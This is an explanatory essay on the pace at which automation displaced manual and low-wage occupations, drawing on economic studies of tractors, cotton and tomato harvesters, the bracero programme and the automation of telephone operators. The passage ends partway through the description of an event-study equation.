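# How fast automation has displaced manual and low-wage jobs

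## What displacement means and how its speed is measured

Automation means having a machine do a task that a person did before. Over the past two centuries, machines have taken over much of the work of harvesting crops, weaving cloth and connecting telephone calls, and people have argued throughout about how many jobs would go and how soon. English textile artisans smashed machinery in the early 19th century because they feared losing their livelihoods. That fear has returned several times since, although the share of people in paid work rose over the 20th century, as the economist David Autor points out in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014).

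National employment can hold steady while a single occupation collapses. The speed of the decline matters a great deal to the people in that occupation, because over forty years most of them can work until they retire while fewer young people join, but over five years many lose their jobs in mid-career.

An occupation here is a census or survey category such as "janitors and cleaners", and a task is one activity within it. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) counts 18,796 tasks across 1,016 occupations in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of job descriptions. That is about 18.5 tasks per occupation, so a machine that does one task well rarely does a whole job.

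### Four dates

The measured time a machine takes to replace a group of workers depends on which events mark the start and end of the count. The main candidates are when an inventor gets the machine to work, when a customer first uses one commercially, when most of the employers who could use it do so, and when employment in the occupation falls. Decades can separate these events, and employment may never fall.

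In a hypothetical case, engineers demonstrate a hedge-trimming robot in year 0. A landscaping firm buys the first one in year 8, most such firms own one by year 25, and the number of people who trim hedges for a living starts to fall in year 30. A prediction made in year 0 that robots would be trimming hedges within ten years would be right about the first sale, but 20 years too early if read as a prediction about jobs.

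Economists have good data on the first part of this sequence, the adoption lag, which is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a given place. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average lag of 45 years, with newer technologies arriving faster. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years, falling from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 for those from after 2000. Part of that drop is probably because a technology invented in 2005 hasn't existed long enough to show a 50-year lag. Neither study counts jobs, and both averages include many poor countries, which tend to adopt late.

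Diffusion, the spread from first use to general use, typically follows an S-shaped curve. The economist Zvi Griliches fitted one in 1957 to the share of US corn land that farmers planted with hybrid seed, and others have used the same form since:

Y = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here Y is the share of possible users who have adopted by year t, K is the share that will eventually adopt, b sets the speed of adoption, and a sets how early or late the curve rises. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the final level takes about 4.4/b years, or 22 years if b is 0.2. The curve is nearly flat at the start and steepest in the middle, so the number of early users is a poor guide to the pace a decade later. The curve also leaves out how much each user uses the machine, so a farm with one tractor counts the same as a farm with ten.

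### Losing tasks and gaining workers

Displacement is the loss of jobs in an occupation because machines do its tasks. Employers may lay people off or rely on attrition, which means not replacing those who quit or retire. Net employment change is the change in the number of people in the occupation from all causes, including growth in demand. Official statistics record net employment change, so researchers have to infer displacement.

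Automation can displace workers in an occupation even as total employment in it grows. Suppose a region's warehouses employ 1,000 packers, who send out 10 million parcels a year. A machine takes over taping and labelling, which had filled 30 percent of each packer's day. The same 10 million parcels now need only 700 packers, so displacement alone comes to 300 jobs. But delivery gets cheaper, and orders climb to 15 million. At the new pace of roughly 14,300 parcels per packer, the warehouses need 1,050 packers, 50 more than before the machine. If orders had grown by less than 43 percent, the number of packers would have fallen.

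The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. If packers' wages were the whole cost of a delivery, and sellers passed on the whole saving, an elasticity of about one would be enough to keep employment steady. In practice packing is only part of the cost, so the price falls by a smaller percentage than the labour needed per delivery, and keeping employment steady would take a higher elasticity. Orders can also grow for reasons unrelated to the machine, such as a larger population.

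The US Bureau of Labor Statistics makes a similar argument about warehouses, and adds that once online shopping stops growing, further automation cuts jobs because rising demand no longer offsets the losses. An occupation can therefore grow for decades while it automates and then shrink, even if the technology improves at the same rate throughout.

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes two opposing effects of automation on the demand for labour. The displacement effect reduces demand because machines take over tasks, while the productivity effect increases it because lower costs raise demand for the tasks that people still do. Whether employers want more or less labour depends on which effect is larger. New tasks also add to the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that about half of employment growth between 1980 and 2015 came in occupations whose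 job titles or tasks had changed.

Automation can affect workers within one occupation differently. In Autor's example, cranes, excavators and nail guns let far fewer people finish a given construction job than fifty years earlier. The machines have made the judgement of workers who can operate them more valuable. A labourer who can use a shovel but not an excavator can expect falling wages.

### The annual rate of decline

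To compare a trade that lost a third of its workers in eight years with one that lost 90 percent in fifty, one needs a common unit. The annual rate of decline is the constant yearly percentage fall that would take employment from its starting level to its final level:

r = 1 − (E_T / E_0)^(1/T)

E_0 is employment at the start, E_T is employment at the end, and T is the number of years between them.

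A widely quoted estimate put 47 percent of US jobs at risk of automation over about 20 years. If all those jobs disappeared, 53 percent would remain. The twentieth root of 0.53 is 0.969, so the annual rate of loss, r, is about 3.1 percent. Dividing 47 by 20 gives 2.35 percent, which is too low because each year's percentage applies to fewer jobs than the year before. At that rate, 62 percent of the jobs would remain after 20 years.

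The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a loss of 25 percent per decade as a comparable pace. After two decades at that pace, about 56 percent of the original jobs remain (0.75 × 0.75).

| Jobs lost | Period | Annual rate of decline | Years to halve at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 10 years | 2.8 percent | 24 |
| 47 percent | 20 years | 3.1 percent | 22 |
| 50 percent | 10 years | 6.7 percent | 10 |
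| 90 percent | 20 years | 10.9 percent | 6 |

Whether an employer can cut jobs at a given rate without layoffs depends on attrition. If 5 percent of its staff quit or retire each year, it can shrink the workforce by 3 percent a year by replacing only two of every five who leave. With the same turnover, shrinking it by 11 percent a year would require layoffs.

The choice of years also affects the measured rate. Suppose employment stays level for ten years and then halves over the next ten. The decline is 3.4 percent a year over the full twenty years and 6.7 percent a year over the second ten. Because new technology tends to spread slowly at first, measuring from its invention usually gives a slower rate of decline than measuring from peak employment. And because r describes net employment change, it includes the effects of imports, changing tastes and recessions as well as machines.

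### Why low pay slows automation

Even if a machine works perfectly well, a firm buys it only if its yearly cost is less than the yearly wages it saves. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) states the condition for each task and each firm: the machine must be capable of the task, and its cost, C_M, must be less than the cost of the human labour, C_H.

In one example, a bakery employs five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients for spoilage takes about 6 percent of a baker's time, so a camera system that took over this task would save about $14,000 a year. Building and maintaining the system would cost far more than that, so the bakers continue to check the ingredients themselves.

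Wages directly affect whether an employer gains by automating. Suppose a floor-cleaning machine costs $27,000 a year, including a share of the purchase price, interest, upkeep and power, and saves 1,500 hours of work. An employer who pays cleaners $12 an hour would save only $18,000 in wages and would not buy it, while one who pays $25 would save $37,500 and would. The break-even wage is $18 an hour. If the machine's yearly cost then falls by 5 percent a year, the low-wage employer will also buy one about eight years later. Low pay delays automation, and the length of the delay depends on how fast machines get cheaper. Higher wages shorten the delay, and farm history provides some of the best evidence that scarce labour speeds adoption.

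Scale matters as much as pay. If the cleaning machine could run two shifts at little extra cost, it would save 3,000 hours and pay for itself at a wage of about $9. Svanberg and colleagues call the scale at which machine and human cost the same the minimum viable scale. They estimated that, at the costs of the time, US firms would find it worthwhile to automate tasks accounting for only 23 percent of the wages paid for work that computer vision could do. With a later model, Li and colleagues put the share at about 11 percent for firms acting alone, and much higher if one supplier spreads the cost over a whole economy. Most of the saving in their model comes from automating part of a task and leaving the rest to people, because raising accuracy from good to near-perfect is often too expensive to be worthwhile. Both estimates come from cost models of machine vision, and cheaper systems would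 raise both shares.

Low pay tends to delay automation, but it may also mean that fewer new jobs follow when automation arrives. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that when a machine is only slightly cheaper than the low-paid workers it replaces, the productivity gain is small. Prices then hardly fall, demand hardly grows, and little offsets the displacement.

### Routine and non-routine work

The adoption rule applies only to machines that can do the task. For most of the computer age, the best guide to what machines could do was the distinction between routine and non-routine tasks in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003). The paper defines a task as routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line and moving a windshield into place on an assembly line are both routine. A task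 is non-routine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them as a program.

Autor and colleagues divided tasks into four groups, according to whether they were routine or non-routine and physical or mental. They predicted that computers would replace a great deal of labour in routine manual tasks, such as sorting and repetitive assembly, and in routine office tasks, such as record-keeping and calculation. They expected computers to make workers more productive at non-routine mental tasks, such as legal writing and managing people. For non-routine manual tasks, such as janitorial services and truck driving, they expected "limited opportunities for substitution or complementarity".

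Driving and gardening count as nonroutine tasks, which surprises people because they are everyday activities that often require little schooling. The definition depends on whether a task calls for adjusting to the situation, not on how dull or low-status it is. A driver in city traffic has to judge what a cyclist is about to do, and a gardener has to prune each shrub differently. Autor later listed grounds maintenance, cleaning and food preparation among the manual tasks that call for this kind of adjustment.

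How easily a task can be automated depends as much on the surroundings as on the movement involved. Autor and colleagues cite the observation by Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, that control of the environment is a substitute for flexibility. It is much easier to automate picking up a part that always lies in the same spot than picking up a toy from a bedroom floor. Engineers can therefore sometimes automate non-routine work by rearranging the workplace until the task becomes routine. A machine also does not have to copy everything the worker did. Cash machines took over many of a bank teller's functions, although they could not verify a signature or make conversation.

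Two paradoxes help explain why ordinary physical skill was hard to program for so long. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of a driver's skill, which no amount of theory about cars can replace. A programmer has to spell out each step, but people cannot spell out how they keep their balance or recognise a weed. Autor named this obstacle Polanyi's paradox. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, describes the odd result that computers reached adult level at checkers fairly easily, while the perception and mobility of a one-year-old child remained out of reach.

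Autor prefers Polanyi's version because it also explains the ranking. People invented arithmetic and formal logic and wrote down the rules before anyone built a computer, but sight and movement evolved without anyone having to write down their rules.

Non-routine work could still decline, however. In the US data that Autor and colleagues assembled, the index of non-routine manual work fell from 50 in 1960 to 41 in 1998. It fell fastest in the 1960s, before computers had spread, and hardly at all in the 1990s. The category was a prediction about which work rule-following machines could take over, and other forces were reducing non-routine manual work anyway.

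The 2003 paper also limited its prediction to the technology of its time, describing driving as beyond programmable rules "at present". Two years later, self-driving vehicles succeeded in a public demonstration. By 2014, Autor was describing how computer scientists hoped to get round Polanyi's paradox by building machines that learn from human examples, so that nobody has to state the rules.

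## Farm workers: tractors, cotton pickers and tomato harvesters

More than 40 percent of American workers were farmers or farm labourers in 1880. By 1970 about 3 percent were, and today fewer than 2 percent are. Between 1880 and 1970 the share fell by an average of about 2.8 percent a year, or a quarter every decade. No other broad group of US jobs has lost so much of its share of the workforce. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) tracked the decline through the census in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*.

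Deming and colleagues describe a steady loss of about four percentage points per decade in farming's share of employment, but the decline got much faster relative to the share still farming. A drop from 40 percent to 36 over a decade is about 1 percent a year, while a drop from 8 percent to 4 is almost 7 percent a year.

### The share fell long before the numbers did

In the first thirty years of this decline, the farm population rose from 22 million in 1880 to 32 million in 1910, while its share of the national population fell from 44 to 35 percent, according to Olmstead and Rhode in *Farms and Farm Structure*. The share fell because towns and factories were growing faster.

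The farm population stayed between 30.5 and 32.5 million from 1910 to 1940. During the worst of the Depression, from 1931 to 1933, some 750,000 more people moved to farms than left them. But more than 15 million people left farming between 1945 and 1960. About 16 million remained in 1960, and fewer than 5 million in 2000. If the 1940 figure was about 30.5 million, the farm population shrank by 3.2 percent a year from 1940 to 1960 and by about 2.9 percent a year from 1960 to 2000.

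These figures count everyone living on a farm, including children. Hours of work show a similar break, but earlier. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, by Manuelli and Seshadri, reports that total hours worked on US farms were roughly constant from 1910 to 1930 and then fell by 76 percent by 1970, or 3.5 percent a year.

How fast farm jobs seem to have disappeared depends heavily on the measure. By 1910, the share of people working in farming had been falling for decades, though their number was still growing. Within the national totals, the farm population was already falling after 1900 in the Northeast and North Central states, while in the South and West it grew until 1935.

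Farm output kept rising as farm work shrank. Cheaper food did little to save jobs, because people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper. Many of the people who left farming were farmers' children who took other work, not workers who were laid off. The share of farm operators under 35 fell from about 29 percent in 1910 to 8 percent in 1997. Better pay in town contributed to this shift as much as farm machinery did.

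### Tractors

The gasoline tractors of the 1900s were huge and modelled on steam ploughs. They could plough and harrow, but they couldn't work among growing plants, so a farmer who bought one usually had to keep horses as well. There were about 1,000 tractors on American farms in 1910, 246,000 in 1920 and 920,000 in 1930. The number passed 4 million in 1953 and levelled off at around 4.5 million.

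Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, measured the spread of tractors by the percentage of farms that had one and by tractors' share of all the pulling power on farms.

| Year | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm horsepower |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.6 percent | 11 percent |
| 1930 | 13.5 percent | 40 percent |
| 1940 | 23.1 percent | 65 percent |
| 1950 | 46.9 percent | 88 percent |
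| 1959–60 | 72.3 percent | 97 percent |

Tractors reached the halfway mark in the early 1950s if measured by the number of farms, but in the 1930s if measured by horsepower, because the big farms bought first. The turning point comes earlier still if measured by the new pulling power that farmers added each year. Horses made up only 15 to 30 percent of it by the mid-1920s, apart from a brief rebound in the Depression. Horse breeders had anticipated the change, and in six leading breeding states the number of licensed stallions and jacks typically fell by more than two-thirds in the decade after 1915. Farmers kept using the horses they had, and the average age of a draft animal rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935.

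Everyone agrees that the change took half a century partly because early tractors could do only some of the work that horses did. Henry Ford's mass-produced Fordson came out in 1917. The Farmall of 1924 was the first general-purpose tractor, able to cultivate between rows, and among the first that could power the equipment it towed. Rubber tyres, introduced in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. Each improvement let tractors take over another task that had kept horses on the farm. *Scale Versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) explains the pace of the change mainly by this widening range of uses.

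Olmstead and Rhode add two economic causes: larger farms, and falling tractor and fuel costs relative to wages. A tractor costs much the same whether it works 50 acres or 300, so buying one became profitable sooner on large farms. Using state data from 1920 to 1959, they estimated that a 10 percent increase in cropland per farm raised the odds of having a tractor (farms with one divided by farms without) by about 8 percent. Buying a tractor also led farmers to seek more land. In a 1916 Illinois survey, about a third of the owners who found their tractors profitable had expanded, by an average of 120 acres. Yet growth in farm size accounts for only about 8 percent of the spread of tractors from 1920 to 1960, and the fall in relative costs accounts for another 22 percent. Their estimates link most of the rest only to the passage of time, which covers better machines and better information.

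They also attribute the slow spread of tractors to falling horse prices. As tractors replaced horses, demand for horses fell, and by 1925 a horse was worth less than half its 1915 price after inflation. Feed got cheaper too. This made farmers slower to switch to tractors, particularly in the South. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3 percent of farms had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices there had already halved in five years because tractors were replacing horses elsewhere. Some Californian tractor dealers took horses in trade and shipped them south.

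Manuelli and Seshadri dispute that tractor adoption was delayed. They built a model in which farmers can rent any machine or animal and always choose the cheapest mix, and gave it the actual prices, wages and interest rates of 1910 to 1960. The model produced an S-shaped adoption curve close to the real one. Wages are a large part of the reason. Horses needed much more labour than tractors, and farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934 and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model gives about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s. With tractor quality held at its 1910 level, it falls short by much more. Holding horse prices fixed hardly changes the result, because buying the animal was a small part of the cost of using horses.

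The model's success is a little less impressive than it looks, since Manuelli and Seshadri chose its parameters to match the stock of tractors in 1910 and 1960. The real test is the path between those years, along with farm employment, which they did not use to tune the model and which it tracks fairly well (a correlation of 0.73). On horses, the two accounts partly address different things, since Olmstead and Rhode's argument includes the fall in the price of feed, the main expense of keeping a horse. On either account, tractors spread slowly while they were crude and labour was cheap, and quickly once they had improved and wages had risen.

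The US Department of Agriculture estimated that by 1944 tractors were saving 1.7 billion hours of work a year compared with 1917–1921. Nearly half of that was time farmers no longer spent looking after animals. Olmstead and Rhode extended the estimate to 1960 and found a saving of 3.44 billion hours a year, equal to about 1.7 million full-time workers, or 27 percent of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Their estimate is cautious because it excludes the labor saved by the harvesting machines that tractors pulled and powered. More than half of the saving came after 1944, over thirty years after the first tractors went on sale.

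Milking machines arrived in 1905, but just before the Second World War people still milked perhaps 90 percent of American cows by hand. Many farms had no electricity, and money was short. By 1950 machines milked half the cows, and by the mid-1960s they milked nearly all cows in commercial herds.

### Cotton pickers

The first patents for mechanical cotton harvesters date from 1850. Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting* counts more than 1,800 over the next hundred years, but none led to a commercial success before the 1940s. The design that worked used rotating, moistened spindles to pull the cotton out of its husk. John Rust perfected a spindle machine in 1928.

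When Rust showed his picker to the public in Mississippi in 1936, people expected it to put millions out of work. The *Jackson Daily News* called for it to be sunk in the Mississippi River, according to Cotton Grower's *Out of Necessity Comes Invention*. No such job losses followed for more than a decade. Rust had no money for mass production and doubted that his machine was durable enough to sell, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *John Daniel Rust*. International Harvester, a large equipment maker, announced a production-ready picker in 1942, but wartime limits on steel delayed it. In 1945 there were 107 mechanical cotton pickers in the entire country. When a Mississippi plantation harvested the first commercial crop grown wholly by machine, TIME's *Science* column revisited the 1930s forecasts and called mechanical cotton growing "much more evolutionary than revolutionary".

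International Harvester began commercial production of mechanical cotton pickers in 1948, and by 1951 machines were picking 10 percent of the US crop. About sixteen years later they were picking 90 percent, as Heinicke and Grove (2008) show from government statistics in *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over*. The share picked by hand shrank by about 13 percent a year over that period. By 1969 machines were picking 96 percent. The Southeast started last but went from 10 to 90 percent in only nine years, with the hand-picked share shrinking by about 22 percent a year. These rates are for the crop, not for jobs, but a great many people worked as pickers, and few declines in this history are as steep.

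Cotton farming was slow to mechanize at first, partly because the same workers did different jobs at different times of year. A planter who bought a tractor and let workers go in spring risked having nobody to pick in autumn. Even after picking machines arrived, planters in the humid South, where weeds grow thickly, needed workers to clear them by hand until good alternatives appeared in the 1960s. The dry West had flat fields and fewer weeds, and a machine could run four times as many hours there in a season, so California and Arizona mechanized well ahead of Georgia and the Carolinas.

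Gins, which separate fibre from seed, also needed new equipment, because machine-picked cotton was damper and full of leaves and sticks. In 1946 Congress funded a programme to adapt every stage of cotton growing to the machine, from the shape of the plant to the gin. Yields also rose by 74 percent between the late 1940s and the early 1960s, mostly because farmers used fertilizer and better seed and concentrated on the best land. A mechanical picker covers an acre at the same speed whether the crop is thin or heavy, so higher yields cut the cost of picking each pound.

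The alarm of 1936 came too early, but a decade later experts badly underestimated how widely mechanical cotton pickers would be adopted. In 1947 International Harvester's market researchers put the total potential market at 7,113 machines. They raised the figure to more than 21,000 in 1951 and to 44,480 in 1953, and by 1963 the company alone had sold over 24,000. Government specialists thought Arkansas could reach 10 percent machine picking by 1955, but the state reached 25 percent.

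Rising wages help to explain the spread of the tractor, but not the rush to machine picking. In the twelve states that Heinicke and Grove studied, the cost of machine picking fell by about 4 percent a year. They estimate that this added nearly two percentage points a year to the machine's share of the harvest, which grew by an average of 4.3 points a year. Hand-picking costs mostly drifted down too. Machines reduced the demand for pickers faster than pickers left, so wages fell. Labour shortages during the war may have encouraged companies to develop the picker, but once it was on sale it displaced workers.

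Many of the displaced workers were sharecroppers, who farmed a plot of someone else's land in return for part of the crop, mostly cotton. The South had 776,000 sharecroppers in 1930 and 121,000 in 1959, a decline of 6.2 percent a year. The number of farms run by non-white tenants fell even faster, from 521,000 in 1940 to 86,000 in 1959, or about 9 percent a year.

The mechanical cotton picker was only partly responsible for the decline of sharecropping, which began in the 1930s, when tractors were spreading and federal farm programmes gave landowners reasons to remove tenants. War work in northern cities then drew people away, and the rural black population of the South fell by 21 percent during the 1940s, before the picker had made much difference. In the Southeast, machines were still picking only about a tenth of the cotton in 1960, after most of the sharecroppers had gone. The picker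 ended a system that was already shrinking and made it very unlikely that anyone would rebuild it.

Low wages have kept cotton-harvesting machines out of much of the world. As late as 2000, machines harvested only 20 percent of the world's cotton (Grove, 2000, *The Economics of Cotton Harvest Mechanization in the United States, 1920--1970*). American growers had almost finished switching to machines thirty years earlier.

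### Tomato harvesters

Mechanizing the tomato harvest required a new kind of tomato as well as a machine. The fruit on an ordinary plant ripens over several weeks, so crews pick the same field repeatedly. A harvester can pass only once, because it cuts the whole plant and shakes off the fruit. It needs tomatoes that ripen together, come loose easily and survive the handling. Plant breeders at the University of California developed such a variety while engineers there worked on the machine. The harvester worked for tomatoes grown for canning and sauce, but tomatoes sold fresh were too delicate.

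Tomato harvesters had been available since the late 1950s and roughly doubled the amount one worker could harvest, but for several years few growers bought them. Then, within a few years of 1964, California's canning-tomato growers switched from harvesting almost entirely by hand to almost entirely by machine. Cotton growers had taken sixteen years to make most of the same switch.

The machines doubled output per worker, but people still drove them and rode on them to sort the fruit. If the crop had stayed the same size, full adoption would have removed about half of the harvest jobs. If that took five years, jobs would have declined by 13 percent a year, and much more slowly after that.

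The economists Andrew Schmitz and David Seckler estimated in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare* (1970) that society's gross return on the money spent developing the tomato harvester was around 1,000 percent. The return was still high after subtracting enough to compensate displaced pickers for their lost wages. But nobody compensated the pickers, and Schmitz and Seckler cautioned that a gain large enough to pay the losers does not prove that society is better off when the losers get nothing.

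### The end of the bracero programme

California's growers mechanised when they did because the law changed. From 1942 the United States had admitted Mexican men, known as braceros, for seasonal farm work, typically for six weeks to six months. At its height the programme supplied almost half a million workers a year. The Kennedy administration made braceros more expensive to hire in 1962, and the Johnson administration ended the programme on the last day of 1964. The aim was to raise wages and create jobs for American farm workers.

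Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested whether it did. They went through government and presidential archives to find out how many braceros had worked in each state, which nobody had compiled before. Some states had depended on them heavily and others had none, so the same national policy hit some labour markets hard and left others alone. The researchers compared the states before and after with an equation of this form:

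y_st = α_s + β_t + γ (After_t × Share_s) + ε_st

y_st is the farm wage, or the number of American seasonal workers, in state s at time t. α_s accounts for lasting differences between states, β_t accounts for changes common to the whole country, and ε_st is whatever remains. After_t is 1 once the programme has ended and 0 before. Share_s is the Mexican share of the state's hired seasonal workers in 1955. If removing braceros raised wages, γ should be positive.

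The study tested predictions from standard theory. In a state where braceros were 30 percent of the workforce, losing them should have raised wages by about 12 percent if farmers changed nothing about how they farmed, and by about 3 percent if they could buy more of the equipment they already used. If farmers could switch to a different technology or crop, wages need not have risen at all.

The estimated effect on wages was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the data were precise enough to reject both the 12 percent and the 3 percent predictions. Employment of American seasonal workers did not rise. In the six states that had relied most on braceros (Arkansas, Arizona, California, New Mexico, South Dakota and Texas), farm wages grew more slowly after 1964 than in states that had never had braceros.

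Clemens and colleagues found little sign that former braceros came back illegally. Officials recorded more than 99.5 percent of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 as having returned to Mexico, and arrests at the border did not jump in the following years. Members of Congress from the states that used braceros kept voting for the programme to the end, which is evidence against the idea that growers let it die because machines had already made it unnecessary.

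Farmers' responses varied by crop. Tomato growers in California bought harvesters as soon as the bracero programme ended, while growers in Ohio, where its end made no difference, did not rush to buy them. Production of tomatoes and cotton dipped only briefly. Production of sugar beets, which farmers could mechanize only in part, fell further and for longer. For asparagus, strawberries, lettuce and other crops with no comparable machine, growers mostly produced less. Five of the six such crops in the study showed large and lasting declines relative to the states without braceros. The evidence on machines is weaker than that on wages because it comes from a handful of crops, and Clemens and colleagues call it suggestive.

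In 1965 the economists Lamar Jones and James Christian predicted that more mechanization would almost completely cancel any effect of the workers' departure on wages. They were soon proved right, because the tomato harvester was already on the market. Since the workers left before farms adopted the machines, not every hour of labour the harvester saved was a job lost to it. For crops without a machine, the shortage of workers did not lead to one in time to save the harvest.

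### The crops people still pick by hand

When cotton farming was only starting to mechanize, Fortune's *The Machine and the Farm* explained that picking fruit took a degree of judgement and care that no machine could yet match. Cotton pickers lost most of their work within twenty years, while fruit pickers largely kept theirs. Strawberries, asparagus, head lettuce and most fruit sold fresh are still harvested mainly by hand.

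These are non-routine manual tasks of the kind that Autor and colleagues described. A strawberry picker has to find the fruit under the leaves, judge whether it is ripe, pick it without bruising it and leave unripe fruit nearby for later. Breeding helped machines harvest canning tomatoes because tough skins and dents don't matter in sauce, but they do matter to shoppers buying fresh fruit.

Demand for this labour has grown. The H-2A visa, which lets farms bring in foreign workers for seasonal jobs, is the nearest modern equivalent of the bracero programme. The US Department of Labor approved about 48,000 H-2A jobs in 2005 and roughly 380,000 in 2023. The increase overstates the growth in hand work, because it is partly due to growers replacing unauthorized workers with legal guest workers. Still, it shows that growers have responded to a labour shortage by bringing in more workers, as they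 did before 1964.

Companies have been testing robotic pickers for apples and strawberries for more than a decade. To replace a crew, a robot has to pick cleanly and cost less than the wages it saves, and the picking season may last only a few weeks. Growers can make picking easier for robots by changing the plant and the field, for instance by training apple trees flat against wires so the fruit is easy to see. But an orchard lasts many years, and most growers won't tear one out early to suit a machine they haven't bought.

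## Telephone and elevator operators

Machines replaced nearly all telephone and elevator operators, but only decades after the first such machines appeared. Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889, and push-button elevators arrived in 1892. Yet in the censuses from 1900 to 1970, the number of elevator operators was highest in 1950 and the number of telephone operators was highest in 1970.

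### How the dial replaced the switchboard

Early telephones had no dial. Each subscriber's line ran to a switchboard at a local exchange, and when a caller picked up, a light came on at the board. An operator asked who the caller wanted and plugged a cord into the right socket. In large cities most calls needed a second operator, who rang the person at the other end. At busy times the first operator might connect 200 to 300 calls an hour and the second 800 to 1,000. The first operator also timed the calls and wrote billing tickets. Other operators set up long-distance calls, looked up numbers and dealt with faults.

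Telephone companies treated operators' work as a personal service. In the early decades, an operator knew her 50 to 100 customers by name, took messages and made wake-up calls, according to a history by David Price quoted in Conversable Economist's *Telephone Switchboard Operators* (2020). By 1910, nearly all operators were women, most of them under 26.

In the automatic system, the customer's telephone had a dial. Turning it sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved a series of selectors to complete a circuit to the right telephone. This took over the operator's main task for local calls, but companies still needed people for long-distance calls, information and emergencies.

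### Why one function took nearly ninety years to automate

AT&T ran most of the US telephone network through its regional companies, together called the Bell System. By the early 1920s it was the country's largest employer, and about half its workers were operators. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. The share of Bell telephones with dials reached 32 percent by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The last exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, switched to dial in June 1978.

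Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used AT&T's archives to find out why this took so long. The company had plenty of money and made its own equipment, so the usual obstacles to buying a new machine hardly applied. Part of the early delay was technical. AT&T's first trials, in the 1900s, did not improve service or produce real savings. Its engineers did not recommend automatic switching until 1917, and then only for large cities, where they expected it to cut the number of operators by 70 to 80 percent.

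The other early obstacle was that much of the business depended on the operator. If no operator handled a call, the company needed another way to time and bill it. It also had to rewire exchanges (sometimes in new buildings), hire mechanics, hand out new telephones and teach customers to dial. State regulators had to approve any change in prices.

In cities with several telephone exchanges, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits. Customers couldn't enter a name on a dial that had only numbers, so AT&T printed letters beside the digits to let them dial the first three letters of the exchange's name.

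Feigenbaum and Gross call switching an "integral task", meaning one that many of a firm's other activities depend on. In their model, the cost of activity i, such as billing, is:

g(i) = 1 − ½α(γ_0 + γ_i) − β·1(γ_0 = γ_i)

γ_0 is 1 if the firm has automated switching and 0 if it has not, and γ_i is the same for the work specific to activity i. α is the saving from automating both. β is the benefit of having the two match, and the last term applies only when they do.

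If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, the activity costs 0.80 when everything is done by hand. Automating only the switching raises the cost to 0.85, because the firm loses more from the mismatch than it saves on operators. Automating both cuts the cost to 0.50, but the firm must also pay for changes throughout the business. Automating switching alone loses money whenever β is more than half of α.

Nobody has measured β for AT&T, so the model shows how such a delay could arise but not how much of the actual delay it explains. The staffing records do fit a wider reorganisation. After a city converted, the number of operators fell by nearly half, while telephone companies employed more clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers.

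These obstacles help explain the thirty-year delay before 1919. To explain the next sixty years, Feigenbaum and Gross put more weight on the size of the market. A network with N subscribers has N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, so 1,000 subscribers have about 500,000 and 50,000 subscribers have about 1.25 billion. If the cost of running a network is proportional to its possible connections, a city with fifty times as many subscribers saves about 2,500 times as much by automating. This calculation exaggerates the difference, since people call only a few of the numbers they could. But manual switching got harder as cities grew, because operators had to learn more of the switchboard and more of them had to handle each call.

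AT&T generally converted larger cities first. By 1940 it had at least partly converted 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the study, 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent of the smaller ones. More than two-fifths of Americans still lived in rural areas that year, so very many small exchanges remained to be converted.

Some small independent companies had automated much earlier than AT&T, whose calculations did not apply to every company. A village exchange with few calls still needed an operator all night, and an automatic switch removed that expense, so small exchanges could benefit for a different reason than large ones.

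AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, which may have weakened its incentive to cut costs. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that this caused the delay, because regulators let the company charge more when it invested in equipment. They also point out that automation lasted from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. But both countries had state-owned telephone services, so the comparison does not show how fast competing companies would have automated.

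### What happened when a city converted

The change took only a few minutes, usually after two to three years of preparation. Workers cut the wires to the old switchboard and connected them to the new equipment. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) measured the effect on the women who worked as operators and on the younger women who would otherwise have become operators.

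They dated the conversions from AT&T records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They focused on 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because telephone companies usually converted cities that small all at once. By 1940, 261 of these cities had converted, and the rest served as a comparison group.

The comparison would be misleading if companies had chosen to convert cities where young women's job prospects were already changing. City size was by far the best predictor of conversion, and the study adjusts for it. Among similar cities, the timing could be close to arbitrary. Lawrence, Massachusetts, converted in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not convert until March 1939.

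The study's main equation is an event study, which tracks an outcome by the number of years before or after an event:

Y_ijt = Σ_s β_s D^s_it + ζ_ij + η_jt + φX_ijt + ε_ijt

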